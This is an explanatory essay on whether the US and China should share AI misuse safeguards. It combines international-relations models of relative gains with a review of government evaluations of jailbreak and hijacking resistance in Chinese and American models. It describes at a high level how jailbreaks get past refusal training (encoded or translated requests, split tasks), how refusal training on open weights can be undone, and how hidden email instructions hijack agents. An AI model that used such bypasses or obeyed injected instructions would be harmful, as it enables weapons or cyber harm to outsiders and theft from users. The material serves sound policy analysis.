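# Should rival states share AI misuse safeguards because weak ones cause harm across borders?

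## What relative gains, misuse safeguards and cross-border harm mean

Misuse safeguards are the measures AI developers use to keep people from doing serious harm with their models, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a hospital's computers. The United States and China compete over AI, and their laboratories together build most of the world's leading models. A state whose laboratories have the better safeguards has to decide whether to share them with its rival's laboratories.

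Suppose a laboratory has built a filter for questions about biological weapons, a separate program that screens what a user types before the chatbot answers. It catches more dangerous questions, with fewer false alarms, than the filter of a competing laboratory abroad. The foreign laboratory wants it, and the first laboratory's government must decide whether to allow that. One official objects that the filter took years of work and that the competitor would get a better product for nothing. Another answers that somebody who learns from the foreign chatbot how to grow a pathogen can release it in any city, including one in the officials' own country. Here, the country with the better filter is the sharing state, the competing country is the rival, and everybody outside the two is a third party.

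Scholars of international relations distinguish a state's absolute gain from such a deal, which is how much better off it becomes, from its relative gain, which is how much more it gains than a rival. Suppose sharing the filter is worth 3 to the sharing state, because fewer attacks reach its people, and 5 to the rival, which also suffers fewer attacks and sells more subscriptions. Both states gain, but the sharing state falls 2 behind its rival. A government that cares only about its absolute gain will share, while one that cares only about the gap will refuse. Two governments that care only about the gap can never reach a deal, because any change in the gap that favours one hurts the other. Realists, who stress that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises, expect governments to give the gap a lot of weight. Liberal institutionalists think that states can often enforce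 bargains among themselves. Most governments presumably care about both absolute gains and the gap, and the section "When a state that fears a rival's gains should still share" covers formal models that calculate how much weight a government must put on the gap before sharing stops making sense.

The second official is worried about a cross-border externality. An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the transaction behind it, and it crosses borders when one country's products harm people elsewhere and the producer does not pay for the harm. The rival's laboratory earns money from its chatbot and owes nothing to the victims of an attack abroad, so it has less reason to spend on a filter than it would if it had to compensate them. The victims' government has little power over a foreign laboratory.

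A self-interested argument for sharing can count an outbreak in a third country only to the extent that it harms the sharing state's own people, through infection, disrupted trade or an ally in trouble. That harm can be considerable. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* includes a comparison by Yang and Zhang, in which a cyberattack that shut down much of Chinese manufacturing would hit the world about as hard as the Covid pandemic did. The comparison is loose, but it shows how harm inside the rival's own borders could also hurt the sharing state.

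### The safeguards themselves

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, defines misuse safeguards in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* as technical interventions that developers use to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions from models. Some safeguards apply to people who already have access to a model, some keep dangerous people from getting access, and some keep the other safeguards working as attackers find new methods. The definition excludes protection against model theft. Four measures matter most for the question of sharing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers the strengths and weaknesses of each.

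Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Developers also invent attacks on the model and train it to withstand them, which is called adversarial training. This works, but developers can train only against attacks they know about, so the training is never finished. Users have got round the training by writing requests in Morse code or Swahili, and by splitting a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent. One contest collected over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems.

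A misuse filter, like the one in the opening case, runs on the developer's servers and screens requests, answers or both. Bengio's panel rates filters as very effective against misuse, though they use extra computing power and some attacks still get past them. Account monitoring tracks a user's activity over time so the developer can close the account of someone who seems to be planning an attack. It can also miss a harmful task that a user has split into innocent-looking pieces, and it sometimes hinders honest safety researchers.

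Developers can also remove dangerous material, such as papers on enhancing viruses, before training, so that the finished model lacks the knowledge an attacker wants. Filtering web-scale text is expensive and error-prone. It also seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, so an effective filter may have to remove some legitimate biology too.

Which safeguards remain depends on how the developer releases the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The filter and the account monitor run on the developer's servers, so they don't protect a downloaded copy, and a user with modest skill can undo refusal training by training the model a little further. Teaching the model dangerous material that was left out of its original training is harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*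 (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. Their model was over ten times more resistant to later training on that material than models whose only safeguards were added after the main training run. By contrast, the best techniques for making a finished model "unlearn" such material withstood only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining.

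So the filter in the opening case helps only if the rival's laboratory keeps its model on its own servers. If the laboratory publishes the weights, anyone who wants to misuse the model can run it without the filter. This matters a good deal between the United States and China because Chinese developers publish their weights more often than American ones. Casper and colleagues put the best open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones.

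### Protecting outsiders and protecting the customer

People often use "AI safety" or "hardening" as a single label for two different jobs. Misuse safeguards protect other people from a user who may be an attacker, while product security protects the user from attackers. The standard example of a security failure is hijacking. For instance, a customer asks an AI agent, a program that can browse and act on the customer's behalf, to sort their email, and one message contains hidden instructions that make the agent forward the customer's passwords to a thief.

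Defences against hijacking and safeguards against misuse have very different commercial value. A company choosing an agent to handle its accounts will pay for resistance to hijacking, and Casper and colleagues call worries about reliability and security a leading bottleneck to the adoption of agents. A state that gives its rival a good defence against hijacking therefore helps the rival sell its agents. Hardly anybody pays extra for a chatbot because it refuses to help other people make nerve gas. Customers may even like the product slightly less, since filters sometimes block innocent questions and add to the running cost. The rival still gains from better misuse safeguards, if only because a public disaster with its model would frighten buyers and regulators, but that gain is different in kind and probably smaller.

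Research on protecting outsiders from misuse can overlap with research on protecting customers from hijacking. Adversarial training against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse) and against hijacking both involve inventing attacks and teaching the model to resist them, so a laboratory that learned to do the first well would likely get better at the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same 2025 contest, by Zou and colleagues, for both its count of jailbreaks and its chart of hijacking attacks. A list of dangerous topics to remove from training data, however, does nothing to stop a thief from hijacking a model by email. So it seems easiest for a government to share the protection for outsiders without the protection for customers when the safeguard is a data filter, and hardest when it is a general method of making models robust.

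### Cooperation between rivals on AI safety

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) is the fullest study of the safety research that rival states could share. Written by 22 researchers from Oxford, RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, it begins with why rivals cooperate on strategic technology at all.

States cannot manage some risks alone, such as the use of technology by international criminal groups, so the United States and China have agreed to act together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. A state that leads in a technology may also give some of it away because that serves its own interests, as the United States did in the early 1960s with the locks on its nuclear weapons. Rivals also cooperate to make each other's behaviour more predictable. Under the Open Skies Treaty, they let one another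 fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. Some projects, such as the International Space Station, cost more than one state wants to pay alone. Bucknall and colleagues expect much of this to apply to AI, and they mention that systems built in one country may do damage in a rival one.

They set four risks against these reasons. Joint safety work may advance AI capabilities everywhere, including ones that no state wants. It may help the rival catch up with the leader, which is the simplest form of the worry about relative gains. It may expose secrets from related fields; a joint study of how AI could attack the power grid, for example, would have to describe the grid. And it may give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in software that both sides will use.

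The first two risks arise because safety research sometimes makes models more capable. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model toward the answers they prefer. Researchers valued the method for improving models' behavior, but it also improved their performance. Similarly, telling a model to "think step by step" helps evaluators find the limits of what it can do, and developers later wrote the same instruction into their products.

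Bucknall and colleagues then judge four areas of research against the four risks. Verification means technical ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are written standards and agreed best practices. Infrastructure covers shared software and computing clusters, and evaluations are tests of what models can do.

| Area | Pushes the frontier forward | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Opens the way to hostile acts |
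|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

They conclude that verification and protocols suit cooperation best, without advising governments to avoid the other two.

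Misuse safeguards are not among the four areas. The closest the authors come is suggesting, in a passage on infrastructure, that rivals could jointly evaluate the systems that monitor and control AI models, which they expect to carry less risk than jointly evaluating the models. But testing safeguards together is different from handing them over. The authors also leave the benefits of cooperation in each area to later work, so a government deciding about the filter gets a good checklist of risks but no benefits to weigh against them.

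The checklist can be applied to the filter, although the judgments below extend the authors' own. A filter sits outside the model and does not make it more capable, so sharing one should advance frontier AI very little, much less than learning from human feedback did. It might help the rival catch up by making its product fit for wider release. Revealing secrets is the harder problem, because the filter has to be trained on examples of dangerous questions, and a good collection of those is close to a list of what a weapon-maker needs to know. Evaluations in the same field score poorly on the checklist for the same reason. A filter is also easier to get round when many people know how it works.

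### The argument in five premises

The case for sharing misuse safeguards with a rival circulates in pieces, and the numbered form below is a reconstruction.

1. The rival's safeguards are weaker than those of the sharing state. ("How weak the safeguards on Chinese models are" tests this.)
2. The harm that results crosses borders and reaches third parties and the sharing state. ("Who is harmed when a rival's model is misused")
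3. Shared research would prevent a good part of that harm. ("How much misuse shared safeguards research could prevent")
4. The advantage that sharing hands to the rival is smaller than the harm it avoids. ("What better safeguards are worth to the rival's sales" estimates the advantage, "What the United States shared of its nuclear weapon locks" looks at a precedent, and "Does the harm outweigh the rival's gain?" makes the comparison.)
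5. No cheaper remedy would do the same job. ("Other ways for the threatened state to reduce the harm")

A government needs all five to claim that sharing is in its own interest, but they are not equally accepted among people who write about the subject. In practice, the claim that a rival's safeguards are weak is about Chinese models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reports that leading Chinese models match Western ones on tests of biological knowledge that could be used for good or harm, but have much less effective safeguards. An article in Tech Policy Press says that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuses requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models do, and argues that developing shared practices with China is in the American interest.

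The most widely accepted claim is that the harm crosses borders. In Washington, Daniel Castro makes it in a column that his think tank summarises as *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), and Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* argues that the US and China share an interest because attacks by such actors endanger infrastructure in both countries. In Beijing, Tsinghua CISS, a security-policy centre at Tsinghua University, has published the same view. Casper and colleagues, whose contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, write that misuse in one place "can cause harm anywhere in the world". These sources don't establish how the harm is distributed among countries. Not everyone who accepts the claim wants to share safeguards. Castro asks for joint research, incident reporting and joint testing, all of which a government could agree to without sharing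 its best filter.

The prevented share, f, is the fraction of the expected misuse harm that sharing safeguard research would avert. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute describes a method that could help estimate f. Testers attack a safeguard and record how much effort it takes to get past it, then use a risk model to estimate from that effort how many would-be attackers would give up. The institute meant this for a single developer judging its own product. Estimating f for a rival's product also requires judging whether the rival's laboratory would use the research it received. Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to apply them. If they are right, a rival with weak safeguards may lack motivation more than knowledge, in which case f would be small however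 good the shared research is.

Casper and colleagues think rival countries can agree on research priorities and share much of what they learn "at little to no competitive cost". They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety. One of their examples is sharing filters for training data, since these are easy to pass on and no developer benefits from having bioweapon protocols in its data. They make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, and a government might well consider its laboratory's best filter sensitive. The aviation comparison may also apply only partly to AI, because a crash of either company's aircraft makes passengers nervous about both, while a failure by one AI developer may not damage trust in its rivals as much.

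The case for sharing fails if another remedy would work as well and require the sharing state to give up less, though advocates can easily leave this premise unstated. If the state can protect its people just as well by hardening its own hospitals and laboratories, it has no reason to give the rival anything. ChinaTalk concludes from the weak safeguards on Chinese models that China has an especially strong case for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which can restrict an attacker's supplies whichever model the attacker used. States can also combine remedies. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping the new talks between the two governments to a modest exchange of technical best practices, which would require the sharing state to give up less than handing over its filter.

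## When a state that fears a rival's gains should still share

Two governments can agree on how much harm a shared safeguard would prevent and how many sales it would cost, yet disagree about sharing it because one cares more about its rival's gains. So whether the fourth premise holds, that the harm avoided exceeds the advantage the rival gains, depends partly on how much a government cares about the gap between the two states.

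The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this into a formula in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), a realist critique of liberal institutionalism. Let V be the state's own payoff, W the rival's payoff, and U the value that the state's government puts on the outcome:

U = V − k(W − V)

The number k is the government's sensitivity to the gap between its payoff and its rival's. If the rival's payoff is larger, the government subtracts k units for every unit of the gap. If its own payoff is larger, the bracket turns negative and the lead adds to U. The scholars Grieco was criticising assumed, in effect, that k is zero and a state looks only at V. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992), a critique of Grieco, reports that he thought k was above zero even between allies. It is presumably higher between the United States and China.

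### From the formula to a rule

A government deciding whether to share needs to know how U would change. Write ΔV for the difference that sharing makes to its own payoff, compared with refusing, and ΔW for the difference it makes to the rival's. U then changes by ΔV − k(ΔW − ΔV), which is the same as (1 + k)ΔV − kΔW. When sharing benefits the rival, the government should share if

(1 + k)ΔV > kΔW

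With k = 0, the right-hand side is zero, and the government shares whenever it gains anything. With k = 1, the rule becomes 2ΔV > ΔW, so the government shares if it gains more than half as much as the rival. As k grows, 1 + k and k become nearly equal, so a government with a very large k shares only if it gains roughly as much as the rival or more.

In the filter example from the previous section, sharing was worth 3 to the sharing state and 5 to the rival. Sharing therefore changes U by 3 − 2k, so the government should share as long as k is below 1.5. The two officials could agree on every fact about the filter and still disagree about sharing it if one puts k at 1 and the other at 2.

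Grieco also stated his view in words, and this version is stricter than the formula. It holds that a state will turn down a deal that brings it large gains if it expects its partner to gain more. Lieshout shows that the two versions conflict. If a deal brings a state 25 units and its partner 60, the state refuses under the verbal version because its partner gains 35 more. Under the formula with k = 0.7, the state accepts because 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero. Lieshout counts this as a flaw, since Grieco wanted k to make cooperation harder. But the formula is more useful for a decision about safeguards, because it lets a government weigh its worry about a rival's gains against its own gains.

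Lieshout's other main objection is that Grieco neglects the status quo, meaning what happens if the states don't cooperate. A state may hate that an ally will gain more from an alliance, but join anyway because an enemy would otherwise destroy it. The rule above allows for this by measuring both changes against what would happen if the state refused to share, including the attacks that would occur if the rival's models stayed poorly guarded.

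### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose misuse of the rival's models will cause the sharing state 10 units of harm and the rival 4. These are expected values, so the 10 could stand for a 1 percent chance of an attack that costs 1,000. Sharing research on hardening the models would prevent a fraction f of the harm, which depends on the quality of the research and on whether the rival's laboratories use it. Whatever the effect on misuse, the rival's products become easier to sell. The rival earns 3 units from this, and the sharing state loses 2 units of sales. (The rival earns more than the sharing state loses because some of its new customers would otherwise have bought nothing.) Then:

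ΔV = 10f − 2

ΔW = 3 + 4f

With k = 0, the government needs 10f − 2 to be above zero, so sharing pays if f exceeds 0.20. With k = 1, it needs 2(10f − 2) to exceed 3 + 4f. That simplifies to 16f > 7, so f must exceed about 0.44. With a very large k, 10f − 2 must exceed 3 + 4f, and sharing has to prevent about 83 percent of the harm. For any k, the threshold is

f > (2 + 5k) / (10 + 6k)

The top line is the sharing state's lost sales plus k times 5, the amount by which the sales alone widen the gap. The bottom line is the harm that full prevention would spare the sharing state plus k times 6, the amount by which that harm exceeds the harm spared to the rival. At f = 0.5, the sharing state gains 3 and the rival gains 5, as in the filter example.

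The changes in payoff rise linearly with f, so a government that is unsure about f can use its average estimate. If it thinks sharing is equally likely to prevent 60 percent of the harm or none of it, it can treat f as 0.3. That is enough to justify sharing at k = 0 but not at k = 1.

Suppose misuse also does 20 units of harm in third countries, and the sharing state counts this harm at one tenth of its size. It might lose 2 units of trade when its customers abroad are in trouble, or its voters might care a little about foreigners. Full prevention is then worth 12 units to it, so ΔV = 12f − 2. The thresholds fall to about 0.17 for k = 0, 0.35 for k = 1 and 0.63 for a very large k.

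The table compares these results with those for three other ways of dividing the harm between the two states. The effects on sales are the same in every row.

| Harm that full prevention would spare | k = 0 | k = 1 | Very large k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing state 10, rival 4 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| The same, plus third parties 20, valued at one tenth | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sharing state 10, rival 10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | never pays |
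| Sharing state 10, rival 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Sharing state 4, rival 10 | 0.50 | never pays | never pays |

### Why it matters who suffers the harm

Lost sales and prevented attacks affect the gap between rivals differently. When the rival's laboratory wins a contract, the sharing state's laboratory often loses it. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a political scientist, compares bargaining between states to dividing a dollar, where one side can get more only if another gets less. The essay treats benefits that come later as a separate "dividend". In 1993, China and India agreed to respect the existing line along their disputed border. Any goodwill that followed was a dividend, but India still ended up with less land than it wanted. Similarly, sharing safeguards leaves the sharing state with a smaller share of the market but also produces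 a dividend in prevented attacks, which may benefit both states.

If sharing prevents the same amount of harm in both states, that benefit cancels out for a government that cares only about the gap between them. In the third row of the table, sharing leaves the sharing state 5 units further behind at every value of f, because the sales widen the gap and the prevented harm doesn't narrow it. Warning such a government that an engineered pandemic would hurt everyone equally is therefore unlikely to change its mind.

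Most governments probably care about their own payoff as well as the gap, and a big enough common danger can persuade such a government to share. With 10 units of harm on each side and k = 5, no amount of prevention makes sharing worthwhile. With 100 units on each side and the same k, sharing is worthwhile once f exceeds 0.27. Lieshout makes a similar point with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver will swerve, even though the other may come out ahead, because a crash would be a disaster.

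Harm to third parties counts in V only as far as the sharing state suffers from it or cares about it. Advocates who weigh total worldwide harm against lost sales are using a standard other than self-interest. A government with a large k also has to consider whether the same channels hurt the rival. If the rival also suffered a loss equal to one tenth of the harm to third countries, the threshold would rise back to 0.83 for a very large k but stay at 0.17 for k = 0.

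The argument for sharing is strongest when the harm falls mainly on the sharing state, for example when criminals use the rival's models to attack the sharing state's hospitals and banks. Preventing those attacks makes that state better off and closes the gap with its rival. Even a government that cares only about the gap would then share if it expected sharing to prevent more than half the harm.

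The last row of the table shows the opposite case, where the rival's own people suffer most. Once k is above about 0.18, no amount of prevention justifies a gift. A government with a very large k might even be pleased if a rival suffered from its own badly guarded models. But in this case the rival has strong reasons to buy or build better safeguards itself. The section "Who is harmed when a rival's model is misused" covers where the harm from real misuse falls.

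### Exchanging instead of giving

The calculations so far assume that one state gives and the other only receives. Suppose instead that each state has safeguards research that the other lacks, and that giving it away is worth 3 to the giver and 5 to the receiver. If both give, each gets 8 and there is no gap. A government with k below 1.5 gives whether or not the other does. For a government with k = 2, giving without receiving is worth 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, and receiving without giving is worth 5 + 2 × 2 = 9. It therefore does better by withholding, whether the other gives (9 against 8) or withholds (0 against −1). If both governments have k = 2, both withhold and get 0, although each would get 8 if both gave.

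Game theorists call a situation like this a prisoner's dilemma. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states and gives good reason to treat their relations as a prisoner's dilemma. He added that this concern matters much less if the states wouldn't face a dilemma when each looked only at its own gains. That fits the example, where the concern changes nothing until k passes 1.5.

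The governments can escape the dilemma by making the exchange a single bargain, so that neither can take the other's research without handing over its own. They can also deal repeatedly, so that each has something to lose by cheating. The 2024 essay illustrates this with a version of the dilemma in which each player loses 5 if both defect and 1 if both cooperate. Over three rounds, each loses 15 if both always defect and 3 if both always cooperate. Repetition is a weaker remedy in international politics, according to the essay, because a state that can eliminate its opponent doesn't have to worry about the next round.

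The first premise is also a problem for an exchange of safeguards research. A rival with weaker safeguards has less research to offer in return, but it could compensate the sharing state in other ways. If the sharing state gains 3 and the rival gains 5, a licence fee of 1 would leave both with 4. The rival could also provide reports of attacks it has seen on its own models, if the sharing state found those useful. Such compensation would answer the first official's objection that the competitor gets a better product for nothing.

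### Two leading states and many buyers

Snidal mainly argues that relative gains matter less when there are more than two competitors. Suppose, for example, that the sharing state compares itself with the average of two other states, a rival that gains 5 from the deal and a bystander that gains nothing. The average gain is 2.5 and the sharing state gains 3, so sharing improves its relative position however large k is. A state that refused every deal in which its partner gained more would protect its position against each partner but fall behind the states that kept making deals with one another.

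Realists can answer that governments don't worry about every country equally. If the government gives the rival more than 60 percent of the weight in its comparison and the bystander the rest, a large enough k makes it refuse again. For example, a large lead over Portugal would do little to reassure American officials about a Chinese lead in AI. The AI market has two leading states and many countries that mostly buy from them. Snidal thinks worries about relative gains could still shape who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate. His argument from large numbers therefore does little to reduce k between the United States and China.

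Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, gives realists a further reason for doubt. He argues that states compare their gains in percentages and that new states mostly appear when existing ones break up. If so, concern about relative gains can continue to inhibit cooperation as the number of states grows. Break-ups have little to do with the AI market, where the other countries are buyers that already exist, but percentages could matter a good deal. If the sharing state's AI industry is worth 100 and the rival's is worth 50, a gain of 3 is 3 percent for the sharing state, while a gain of 5 is 10 percent for the rival. Counting in percentages makes sharing look worse to the state with the bigger industry.

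The buyers still affect the decision in other ways. Their choices determine how many sales the sharing state loses, and the section "What better safeguards are worth to the rival's sales" covers the evidence. Safer models also protect them. In the version of the worked example with third parties, they suffer 20 of the 34 units of harm that full prevention would avert. If f is 0.5, sharing spares them 10 units, and they could close the gap with the rival by paying the sharing state only 1. They could make that payment by buying more from the sharing state's laboratories, but organising it would be difficult because every buyer would like the others to pay.

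### When the rival can turn its gain into force

Grieco's formula leaves open where k comes from. In 1991 Robert Powell, another political scientist, offered an explanation using a model in which states care only about their own payoffs but may later go to war. A rival's larger gain matters in this model because the rival may use it to attack. If the expected losses from fighting are low enough for an attack to be a real prospect, cooperation breaks down. If they are too high for either side to consider attacking, the states can cooperate even when one gains more. An article on E-International Relations, a website about world politics, draws a similar link between the losses from fighting and the prospects for cooperation.

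Powell's idea gives a rough way to estimate k. Suppose that each unit by which the rival pulls ahead raises the sharing state's chance of military defeat by one percentage point, and that the state would lose 100 units in a defeat. Then it loses 1 unit on average for each unit of the gap, so k = 1. If the gap has no effect on the chance of defeat, k = 0. The gap matters only as far as it makes the state less safe, so k can be above 0 even if the government doesn't resent the rival's success for its own sake.

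On this view, k can vary between deals and over time. The 2024 essay reports that Powell developed the point in 1994, when he argued that scholars had confused an effect with a cause. States' concern for relative gains results from their security situation, so researchers should explain it rather than assume it. This also makes k hard to estimate from governments' past behavior. A government that refuses to share a filter may have a large k, or it may expect that the rival's laboratory would never turn the filter on.

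A filter for questions about pathogens has little military use, because all it does is make a chatbot refuse some requests. A general method for making models resist attack could be more useful, because the rival's armed forces might use it to protect AI agents from hijacking. Powell's test therefore gives a government a reason to set k low for the filter and higher for the general method, even with the same rival. The cost of fighting also favours sharing. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an all-out war would be ruinous for either side, and a small commercial gain is unlikely to make either start one.

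Realists reply that countries with nuclear weapons can still fight limited wars, blockade islands or attack each other's computer networks, and that an economic lead helps with all of these. They add that money from chatbot subscriptions can pay for chips, which a military can also use. Niou and Ordeshook's *Less filling, tastes great* describes the realist view that states may want absolute welfare in the long run, but that threats to their survival force them to watch their relative position, including their economic productivity. Teaching material from the Open University gives a similar example, in which China or the United States might pass up gains in trade because it worries about the other's security position.

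The realist reply that seems hardest to answer is that a government may be confident a rival's extra sales pose no military threat this year, but it can't know what those sales will pay for in ten years. It also can't take back research it has already shared. Both are good reasons to use a higher k than the present situation would suggest.

We can use the worked example to estimate how high k would have to be to rule out sharing. Suppose a government sets k at 5. The threshold for f rises to about 0.68, or to 0.45 if all the harm from misuse falls on the sharing state. If a military defeat would do 1,000 units of harm, a hundred times the expected harm from misuse, then for k to be 5, each unit of the gap must raise the chance of defeat by half a percentage point. With f at 0.5, sharing widens the gap by 2 units, so the government would have to believe that sharing this research made it one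 percentage point more likely to lose a war. That is hard to believe of a filter that stops chatbots from answering questions about pathogens, but easier to believe of a method that would protect the rival's military systems from hijacking.

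## How weak the safeguards on Chinese models are

The first premise is that the rival's safeguards are weaker than the sharing state's. Most of the public evidence for it comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published five evaluations of Chinese models, the last jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). All five compared Chinese models with American ones, but only two compared how often the models refuse harmful requests.

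| Chinese model | Published | What the comparison with American models covered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Refusal under a jailbreak, hijacking, ability |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | Ability and censorship |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Ability and cost |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Refusal and hijacking with American filters on, ability with them off |
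| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Cyber ability, with American filters off |

Evaluators measure refusal by sending each model a list of harmful requests and counting how many it answers. They often resend the requests with a jailbreak, because a model that refuses a plain request may answer a disguised one. The result depends on the list, the jailbreak and whether the developer's filters are running, so percentages from different evaluations aren't directly comparable.

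### How often the models refuse

In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI compared three models by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when the evaluators used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. For requests such as help with phishing and malware, Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives ranges of 95 to 100 percent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 percent for the American models.

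The 8 percent figure makes the American models look safer than they are against a persistent attacker. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in ten would be similar, at 57 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but for an attacker willing to try ten times, the gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap between 94 and 8 percent.

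Results were more mixed ten months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed on July 8, covers a model that was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when the Beijing company Z.ai released it in June. CAISI sent it 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and it refused most of them. It still refused most of them when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

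GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of flaws in software, without stating a malicious purpose. The ten tasks came from ExploitBench, a set of tests by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, and each could run to 300 messages. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks unless the user is open about wanting to attack somebody. This result is hard to judge because security researchers also build exploits, to show that a flaw is real, so a model that refused all such work would turn away honest customers as well as criminals.

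Compared with the American models, GLM-5.2 did worst in biology. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. That fits what Tech Policy Press reported about Kimi K2.5 and bioweapons. CAISI's biology test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so a confident but useless reply counted against a model as much as a dangerous one.

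CAISI's summary of the assessment, CAISI (2026), calls GLM-5.2's performance "mixed" but says the model may be more robust against jailbreaks and hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. Results on hijacking, which endangers the customer rather than outsiders, have changed sharply. In 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow a hijacker's instructions, according to NIST. In 2026, none of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded, though it gave way sooner than the American closed models to attacks that CAISI developed for each model.

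In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that SaferAI, a non-profit, had given GLM-5.2 a series of offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks and that the model refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 seems to contradict CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious cyber requests. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI's tasks, like the ExploitBench ones, had no stated criminal purpose.

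### With the filters on and with the filters off

In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models' capabilities with the developers' filters switched off, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. It used the public versions, with the filters on, to test what they would refuse.

It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 from downloaded weights on its own servers and added no filter, because somebody who downloads the models would run them that way. It didn't test Z.ai's own hosted service and warns that doing so might give different results, especially for safeguards. The refusal figures therefore compare an American model plus a filter with a Chinese model alone.

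CAISI's comparison is a fair test of what a criminal can get hold of, because a criminal can download GLM-5.2 and run it without a filter, while nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can do that with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. But part of the American advantage comes from filters that CAISI left out on the Chinese side, so the comparison is a poor test of whether Chinese researchers know less about safeguards. Settling that would require testing the American models' refusal training with the filters off, or Z.ai's hosted service with whatever filters it has.

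### What the refusals protect

Three of CAISI's five evaluations mostly measure what the models can do. Capability is relevant because a refusal matters only if the model could have helped, but these results are not evidence of a gap in safeguards. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1. Both models solved 40 percent of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while GPT-5 solved about 74 percent. The evaluation did not test refusals or jailbreaks. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, didn't test them either. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier.

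*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that safeguards did not stop Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026, from attempting exploits or offensive operations. The American models in the comparison had their filters switched off, so the evaluation shows what they could do but not how much more often they would have refused. On ExploitBench, the leading American models scored 76.2 percent, Kimi K3 32.2 percent and GLM-5.2 24.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. (CAISI's own assessment two weeks earlier had GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent, so a difference of a few points between tests means little.) The hardest achievement on ExploitBench is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target. The American models managed it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average,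 and Kimi K3 on none.

The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack path ending in data theft. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the whole path in one of ten attempts. TechInformed points out that the evaluators gave the model initial access to the network, which had no defenders to interrupt it. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

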